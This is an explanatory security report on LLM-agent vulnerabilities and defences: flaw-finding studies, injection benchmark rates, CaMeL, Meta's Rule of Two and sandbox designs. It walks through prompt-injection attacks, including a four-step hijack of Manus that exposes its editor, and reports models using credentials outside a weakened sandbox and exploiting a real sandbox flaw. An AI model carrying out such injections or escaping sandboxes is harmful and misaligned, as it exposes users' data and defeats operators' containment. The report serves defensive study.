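*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reported 44 flaws in five widely used coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. The paper's tool maps an agent's components, possible weaknesses and safeguards. It then looks for paths from outside input to a sensitive operation and tests each one in a conversation of up to five turns. Of 70 paths, 44 led to a flaw that the tool could trigger in the running agent.

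Not all 44 flaws are cases of remote code execution. The researchers have described only the 12 that have CVE identifiers, and six of those are categorized as code injection. That category is broad enough to include a flaw in MetaGPT in which a hostile coding standard leads the agent to write insecure database code, which harms the finished program but not necessarily the developer's computer.

A comparison on Langflow is the most useful result for judging the earlier counts. AgentLens found 11 flaws and AgentFuzz found three, partly because AgentFuzz tests only single requests. A third tool, which inspects code without running it, found none but raised alarms over such things as dummy passwords in test files. Zhang and Nian (2026) had reported in *Agent Audit* that the same tool detected 40 of 42 flaws in a set of test samples.

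Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, the agent that the intruder installed through Cline. AgentLens found 15, while the model it uses, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most two on its own. The number of flaws found therefore depends heavily on the search method, and it can rise because the tools improve, even if the software is no less secure than before.

### How many recorded flaws need a model?

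Ma and colleagues used public vulnerability records instead of searching code. They collected every entry in three databases for 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, the programme that received one of the Vanna reports. After they merged duplicates, their dataset, LiLCVE, contained 2,888 records.

Five security researchers then classified each record independently. They identified where the attacker's input enters the software, traced its path to the vulnerable operation through any model output or tool calls, and judged whether the attack could work without the model. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not count a flaw as model-dependent if the evidence was unclear.

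The researchers set aside 2,772 of the 2,888 records as unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, 75 were conventional flaws in LLM software, such as a web address that let an attacker write files anywhere on the server. The other 41, or 1.4% of the original records, were LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. Ma and colleagues found a similar share in an older dataset, where 11 of 1,229 flaws needed a model.

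The 1.4% is consistent with AgentFuzz's results because AgentFuzz looked only for sinks that a prompt could reach, while Ma and colleagues began with every recorded flaw in a wide range of components, including some general computing tools. Their result means most security updates for AI software repair ordinary flaws, but it is a poor measure of the risk in an app that runs generated code.

The 41 flaws fall into five groups. The last column shows how many of them the most successful automated repair system in the study could fix:

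| What happens to the model's output | Flaws | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The software runs it as code or an expression, as in LangChain's LLMMathChain | 20 | 15 |
| A database runs it as a query | 7 | 2 |
| It selects a powerful tool or supplies the tool's arguments | 7 | 2 |
| A page displays it unsafely | 4 | 1 |
| Another program interprets it unsafely | 3 | 2 |

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) have a critical severity score. This is a larger share than in any of Ma and colleagues' comparison groups, though their abstract and main text give different figures for the size of the difference. The high share is unsurprising because nearly half of these flaws involve running code directly. Severity scores describe what an attacker could do with a flaw and don't measure how many attackers have exploited it.

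### Why automated repairs failed

Ma and colleagues tested whether coding agents could patch the 116 relevant flaws. They combined five agents with four models into 20 configurations, although two of the agents could work only on Python projects. A repair counted as successful only if it stopped several variants of the attack and left the software's normal functions working.

On average, the configurations repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, compared with 36.6% of the conventional flaws in LLM software. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 22 of 41, while two agents using the much older GPT-4o repaired only three. Newer models are now available, so these success rates are probably out of date.

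The gap persisted when the researchers adjusted separately for the agent, the programming language, the severity and the year. It shrank considerably when they adjusted for all four together, and they give no margin of error for that result. The evidence that these flaws are harder to repair is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. The developers' own patches also suggest greater difficulty, with a median of 43 changed lines for LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 14 for the others.

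Most of the failed patches met only one of the two requirements. Of 469 failed patches, 219 kept the software working but left at least one variant of the attack open, and 120 stopped the attack but broke a normal function.

LlamaIndex, for example, ran SQL written by a model, and an attacker could use the `ATTACH` command to create files on the server. The coding agent's patch rejected queries that contained certain words, which also blocked harmless queries, such as one with a column named `attach`. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database feature that blocks the action itself, regardless of the query's wording.

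In the chat program ChuanhuChatGPT, the model's answer could contain hostile web code that ran in a user's browser. The coding agent cleaned messages at one point in the program, but some messages bypassed that point and reached the page unchanged. The developers moved the cleaning to the final step before display, which every message has to pass through. In both cases the developers put the control where the model's text took effect, rather than just filtering the text as the agent did.

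Among the large groups, code execution flaws were the easiest to repair, probably because calls to `exec` or `eval` are easy to find. The figures for the smaller groups are much less certain. For unsafe display, for example, a single repair changes the result by 25 percentage points.

The tests used prepared hostile outputs instead of a live model. This made the results repeatable and let the tests check what a patch should ensure, which is that the software stays safe when a model produces harmful output. The tests did not measure how often an attacker could get a model to produce such output.

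### What vulnerability records leave out

Private systems are largely missing from this research. The vulnerability records cover open-source components, and AgentFuzz and AgentLens need access to an agent's source code. A company that fixes a flaw in its own website has little reason to publish a CVE, because no customers need to install an update. Internal tools, such as the analytics tool that NVIDIA's red team attacked, are even harder for outsiders to count.

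Even for open-source software, the number of CVEs is a poor guide to the number of flaws. LLMSmith found 20 flaws, AgentFuzz 34 and AgentLens 44, but when the studies appeared, these had only 13, 23 and 12 CVEs respectively. Some of the remaining flaws had CVEs pending. One CVE covers three LangChain functions, and a single chart flaw in Vanna has two CVEs.

Wang and colleagues' study of GitHub workflows comes closer to a true rate because it started with a large collection of workflows that use AI rather than with known flaws. Its results work out to about four exploitable flaws per hundred workflows. But those workflows were public too, and the figure covers only one way of using agents.

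None of these studies counted victims, and the researchers themselves carried out the attacks in LLMSmith's tests. The severity rating in a vulnerability record doesn't show whether anyone was harmed either. Among the earlier cases, Semantic Kernel's two flaws scored 10 without any confirmed attack, while the advisory for the unauthorized Cline release, which reached real users, has a low rating.

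Attacks may also go unnoticed because a hostile request can look much like normal use in an app's logs, especially when the attacker only has to ask for a calculation or a document search. An operator who doesn't record what the generated code did may have no evidence to report.

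## Defences: resisting injection, restricting tools and isolating code

To run code through a language model, an attacker has to put text in front of the model, get the model to act on it, reach a tool that can run or deliver code, and find something worth taking where the code runs. Defenders can do little about the first step, because reading outside text is usually the agent's job. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) planted a traceable token in hostile text and followed it through 950 runs with five models. The agents read the text every time and differed only in the later steps. Practical defences therefore start with how the model responds to the text.

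### Training models and adding detectors

AI companies train models to ignore instructions that arrive inside a web page, file or email. Many also add detectors, separate programs that look for signs of an attack. Anthropic uses one set of detectors, called probes, to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Another detector checks the model's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. Claude Code's auto mode combines the two and has been the default since August 2026, replacing most requests for user approval.

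Much of the public data on how well models resist injection comes from Gray Swan, a security company that pays people to attack AI agents in open contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed one contest on indirect injection, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded against every model at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

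Gray Swan turns the most effective attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives results for 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. A single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. In the coding scenarios, the rate for 15 attempts was 0.3%. The rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, was 9.2%.

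Google has since caught up. In December, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported newer results from Gray Swan. Within 15 attacks, Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also open-weight. Without further protection, either of these open-weight models is likely to fail against a persistent attacker.

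In OpenAI's tests, few direct attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content had a higher success rate, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

### What a 1% success rate means after 100 attempts

A low rate for one attempt can still mean a high risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, it fails 99% of the time. If the attempts are also independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

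```
Chance that all 100 fail:        0.99^100 ≈ 0.366
Chance that at least one works:  1 − 0.366 ≈ 0.634
```

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent attempts gets in about 63% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* also describes a 1% rate as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from late 2025, which are useful here because they cover up to 100 attempts:

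| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The prediction is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, which an average doesn't show. Suppose half of all targets are immune, and each attempt against the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts now succeed against only 43% of targets, because no number of attempts works against the immune half.

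Anthropic's September figures show the same pattern. In one test of coding agents, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.3% of its attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded. If those attempts had been independent, the attacker would have broken about 18 scenarios, but it broke seven.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure gets better, so the hundredth attempt may be far more dangerous than the first. A text that works against one user of an agent will probably also work against many others with the same model and settings. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. The formula therefore gives roughly an upper limit for an attacker who repeats known tricks, but its result can be much too low for one who adapts.

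To judge these defences, developers need to know how often injection attacks succeed over repeated attempts, but companies don't always publish that rate. When VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents in spring 2026, only Anthropic showed how success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection results.

### Why low rates may not survive a better attacker

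An injection rate describes a model and an attacker together. Gray Swan's automated attacker for coding agents, Shade, trains on the test scenarios before it attacks. In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The following are the shares of attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking:

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
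|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 went from one of the better results to the worst, although the model had not changed. Weeks earlier, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had reported that no attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios. Both results can be right because browsing and coding are different tasks, but the headline would have been a poor guide to Opus 5's security as a coding agent.

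Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because a real attacker can't practise on the victim's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. That is fair, and 57% is not an estimate of the chance that an ordinary hostile README succeeds. But attackers can practise on popular coding agents, because anyone can download one.

The probes cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. But the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40, so detectors like these are most useful against attackers who can make only a few attempts.

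Anthropic also found that one safeguard had weakened another. Fable 5.1 has a filter that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter redirected about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups may not be comparable, since the filter probably picked out the most attack-like requests, but a developer who chooses a resistant model should still check which model answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% with Fable 5.2 in November. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8.

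Independent researchers have found similar gaps. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this target and got his code to run in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. His web page made running the code look like an ordinary step in the user's task, much as 0DIN's setup command did, and contained no harmful order.

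The zero was less precise than it looked. Ten runs of one scenario provide little more information than a few runs, so the result rests mainly on 72 cases. A perfect score on 72 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4% on new cases of the same kind, and it gives no information about other kinds of attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

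Training agents on more injection attacks can leave them easier to hijack, according to research that Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack in slightly different words, so a model can see thousands of examples and learn little about other kinds.

Training and detectors are still worth having because they stop most casual attacks and come with hosted models at no extra effort to users. Developers can't assume they will always work, though, so the next defences limit what a hijacked model can do.

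### Taking away tools and permissions

The simplest restriction is to remove tools that the task doesn't need. An agent that sorts bug reports needs no shell, and Cline has promised that its future agents of this kind won't have one. An injection can't call a tool that the agent doesn't have, however well it is worded. The principle of least privilege applies the same rule to permissions, so an agent gets only the ones its task requires. These restrictions make agents less flexible, and someone has to work out in advance what each agent needs.

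This gets harder when the task does require a shell. Developers often keep the shell and try to block dangerous commands. MS-Agent, a framework from the Chinese AI platform ModelScope, used a blocklist for this. According to SecurityWeek, the blocklist failed in version 1.5.2 because the shell could interpret a command differently from the text MS-Agent had checked. The attacker's commands then ran with all of MS-Agent's permissions, which gave access to keys and configuration files and possibly to the whole machine. In *MS-Agent Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Agents* (Underhill, 2026), Ken Johnson of DryRun Security called it "backwards" to let an agent write arbitrary system commands and check them afterwards. Filters on generated Python, such as PandasAI's, failed for much the same reason.

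An allowlist of commands is better, but only if the permitted commands are narrow. Suppose that the list contains `python`, because the agent has to run a project's tests. Then it also permits:

```
python report.py
```

The command passes the check because it runs an approved program, whatever the file contains. If the agent can also write files, it can put anything in `report.py`. A safer tool would only run the tests and accept no arguments, although an agent that can edit the tests could still change what the tool runs. For an agent that writes and runs software, restricting commands can reduce accidents and block crude attacks, but it can't distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones.

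### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

Some agents need powerful tools and also have to read untrusted text. Their developers can try to prevent that text from determining which tools the agent uses. In 2023, Willison proposed using one model that plans and has access to tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

Under that split, hostile text can't choose the action, but it can still change the data that the action uses, such as the address on an email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, tries to prevent this by labelling every value with where it came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the labels as recording a value's sources and who may read it.

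Suppose that a user asks an assistant to send the sales report to Dana, whose email address is in Monday's meeting notes. People outside the company can edit the notes. CaMeL would handle the task like this:

1. The planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
notes = read_file("monday_notes")
address = extract("Dana's email address", notes)
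report = read_file("sales_report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, runs the first line. It labels the notes as text that outsiders may have written.
3. The second line sends the notes to the other model, which has no tools and returns only an address. An instruction in the notes to delete files has no effect, because this model can't delete anything and the plan is already fixed.
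4. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the notes it came from. It then reads the report and labels it as readable only by company staff.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function written by a developer. The policy looks up the address and finds that it belongs to Dana, who may read the report, so the email goes out.

If an attacker had replaced Dana's address with an outside one, the policy would have blocked the fifth step however convincing the notes were, because it compares labels and doesn't interpret prose.

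Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as eliminating nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the approach to groups of agents, calls the drop in completed tasks comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning in code.

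That percentage doesn't capture two of CaMeL's drawbacks. Somebody has to write the policies, and a careless policy lets attacks through or blocks ordinary work. The planner also has trouble when the next step depends on what the agent finds, because it can't see those findings. For example, a user might reasonably ask the agent to do whatever an email asks, but CaMeL is designed to prevent exactly that.

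This last problem is serious for coding agents, which AgentDojo doesn't test. When a developer asks an agent to get a project running, the commands it needs are in the project's README, which CaMeL would label as untrusted. A strict policy would block those commands from the shell and the task would fail, while a relaxed policy would let malicious commands run along with legitimate ones. CaMeL also wouldn't have protected MathGPT, because it treats the user's request as trusted and MathGPT's attacker was the user. CaMeL suits assistants that handle other people's messages and documents much better than it suits agents that run other people's code.

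Microsoft has developed a related design called FIDES. According to PYMNTS, it uses the fixed rules of information flow control to block indirect injection. Like CaMeL, it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Most developers don't have a custom interpreter and need a quicker way to decide whether a design is too risky. Meta proposed one in *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025. It lists three properties:

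- A: the agent processes input that an attacker may have written.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails and has access to private files could draft replies but would need approval to send them.

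The rule takes very little effort to apply and directs developers' attention to combinations of properties, which led to many of the earlier failures. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually has all three properties because it reads unfamiliar projects, has access to the developer's keys and can run commands with a network connection. Under the rule it needs supervision, although approval steps are an unreliable safeguard.

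Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked A and C together as safe. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. Meta accepted the point and changed the label to "lower risk". This is a large exception for remote code execution, since an agent with A and C may have a shell.

The rule also depends on the developer knowing what the agent can reach. Cline's bug-sorting agent ran in a job that shared a build cache with the job that published releases, a kind of connection that many GitHub users didn't know existed. The agent clearly had A and C but otherwise hardly any access to sensitive systems, so a maintainer who didn't know about the cache could easily have decided that it met the rule.

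The Rule of Two is a design guideline, so no test can give it a success rate. It works best for rejecting bad designs early. An agent that satisfies the rule still needs the protection of a sandbox.

### What different sandboxes share with the host

When other defences have failed and hostile code is running, a sandbox limits what that code can do. Its strength depends largely on what it shares with the host, especially the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls files, memory and network connections, which programs request through system calls. Code that exploits a kernel flaw can usually take over everything the kernel controls.

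| Type | What it shares with the host | What an escape usually takes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and any files and services that the rules don't forbid | A gap in the rules, or a kernel flaw | Careful rules for each system |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw, a flaw in the container software, or loose settings | Setup and some start-up time |
| gVisor | The kernel, but only through a much smaller set of system calls | A flaw in gVisor, then a way past its own restrictions | Slower system calls and file access |
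| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up | A flaw in that software or in the processor | More memory, and hardware that supports it |

Process restrictions leave the program running on the host, but the operating system refuses some of its requests. They add almost no startup delay. Claude Code can use them on a developer's computer, through bubblewrap on Linux and the built-in Seatbelt feature on macOS. Sandboxing can also make an agent more convenient to use. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that it cut approval prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because the agent could work freely inside the permitted area.

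A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program's system calls still go to the kernel shared by the host and other containers. In January 2024, researchers disclosed CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc, the component that starts containers for Docker and many other products. It could let code in a container reach the host's files. Updating runc fixed the flaw, but a public service that constantly runs strangers' code is more exposed to any future flaw of this kind.

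Google's gVisor puts another program between the container and the host kernel. This program handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own, so hostile code never calls the host kernel directly. This slows programs down. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that some file operations were far slower still. Google has improved gVisor since then. Programs that mostly calculate will slow down very little, but those that open thousands of small files, as many software builds do, may still run noticeably slower.

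A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who compromises that kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. Traditional virtual machines started too slowly to use a new one for every small task. Amazon's Firecracker removes most of the simulated hardware and can start a virtual machine in about an eighth of a second, with less than 5 MB of extra memory for each. A service that runs code for many customers has a strong reason to accept that overhead for the added isolation.

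Language models have also become good at finding gaps in sandboxes. Help Net Security reports a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These figures measure the models' behaviour rather than their ability to escape, and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

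Models have also exploited flaws in sandboxes that were not deliberately made vulnerable. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, and the partner then discovered that Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Neither case involved an injection. An attacker who hijacks a capable model could tell it to look for such flaws, so sandbox settings that were adequate for a simple script may not be enough for an agent.

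### Network limits and missing credentials

A sandbox doesn't help much if the attacker doesn't need to escape it. Suppose that a developer runs an agent in a virtual machine, gives it a cloud access key and leaves its internet connection open. Hostile code can send the key out without escaping the virtual machine, and the attacker can then use it from anywhere to take over the developer's cloud account.

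Cutting off network access stops this and also prevents hostile code from downloading more programs or receiving orders. Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both files and the network. Without network limits, the code can send out any file it can read, and without file limits, it may be able to change the settings that restrict the network.

Few agents can work without a network connection, since even a simple project has to download packages. Developers usually restrict connections to an allowlist of sites, enforced outside the sandbox where hostile code can't alter it. But a permitted site may accept data as well as provide it. In October 2025, Rehberger showed that code in Claude's hosted sandbox could send a user's files to an attacker through Anthropic's own API, which was on the allowlist. Developers therefore have to check, for each site they allow, whether an attacker could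 retrieve data sent there.

Credentials are easier to protect, because the developer can keep them outside the sandbox. If a task needs a login, a separate program can hold the key, check each request from the sandbox and add the key before passing the request on. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code handles access to code repositories this way. Hostile code can't take the key and use it after the session ends, but it can still send requests through the program during the session, so the program should refuse anything outside the task, such as a change to another project.

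### Manus: code running in a hosted assistant

The assistant Manus works on a cloud machine, so its users don't have to let it run commands on their own computers. In 2026, Salt Labs reported that an indirect injection in an email had led Manus to run an attacker's code in its runtime, the environment on that machine where its programs execute. The sandbox was meant to confine code to this environment, and the attacker's code was already there, so the damage depended on what else was there and what the machine could contact.

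A separate attack from 2025 gives an idea of how much that can be. Rehberger describes it on his blog, in Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*. The machine that Manus worked on had a code editor that a person could open through a web browser, protected by a password. The attack went as follows:

1. Manus reads text that contains the attacker's instructions.
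2. Following them, it makes the editor reachable from the internet.
3. It visits the attacker's website, and in doing so passes on the editor's address and password.
4. The attacker opens the address and logs in.

Rehberger then had full control of the machine, including its computing power and any secrets, documents and code on it. He didn't have to escape from the machine or find a flaw in the editor. He couldn't reach the user's laptop, which is a benefit of a hosted assistant, but he could reach the documents that the user had given Manus.

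Rehberger reported the problem on 1 June 2025 through Manus's ordinary support address, the only channel he could find. He and Manus then exchanged messages, but he couldn't say which changes Manus had committed to making.

Blocking incoming connections would have made the stolen password useless, and Manus could require the user's approval before allowing one. Limiting outgoing connections is harder. A calculator doesn't need the internet and a coding agent often needs only a short list of sites, but people use Manus to look things up anywhere on the web. For an assistant like that, it is more practical to start each task on a fresh machine that holds only the files and logins the task requires.
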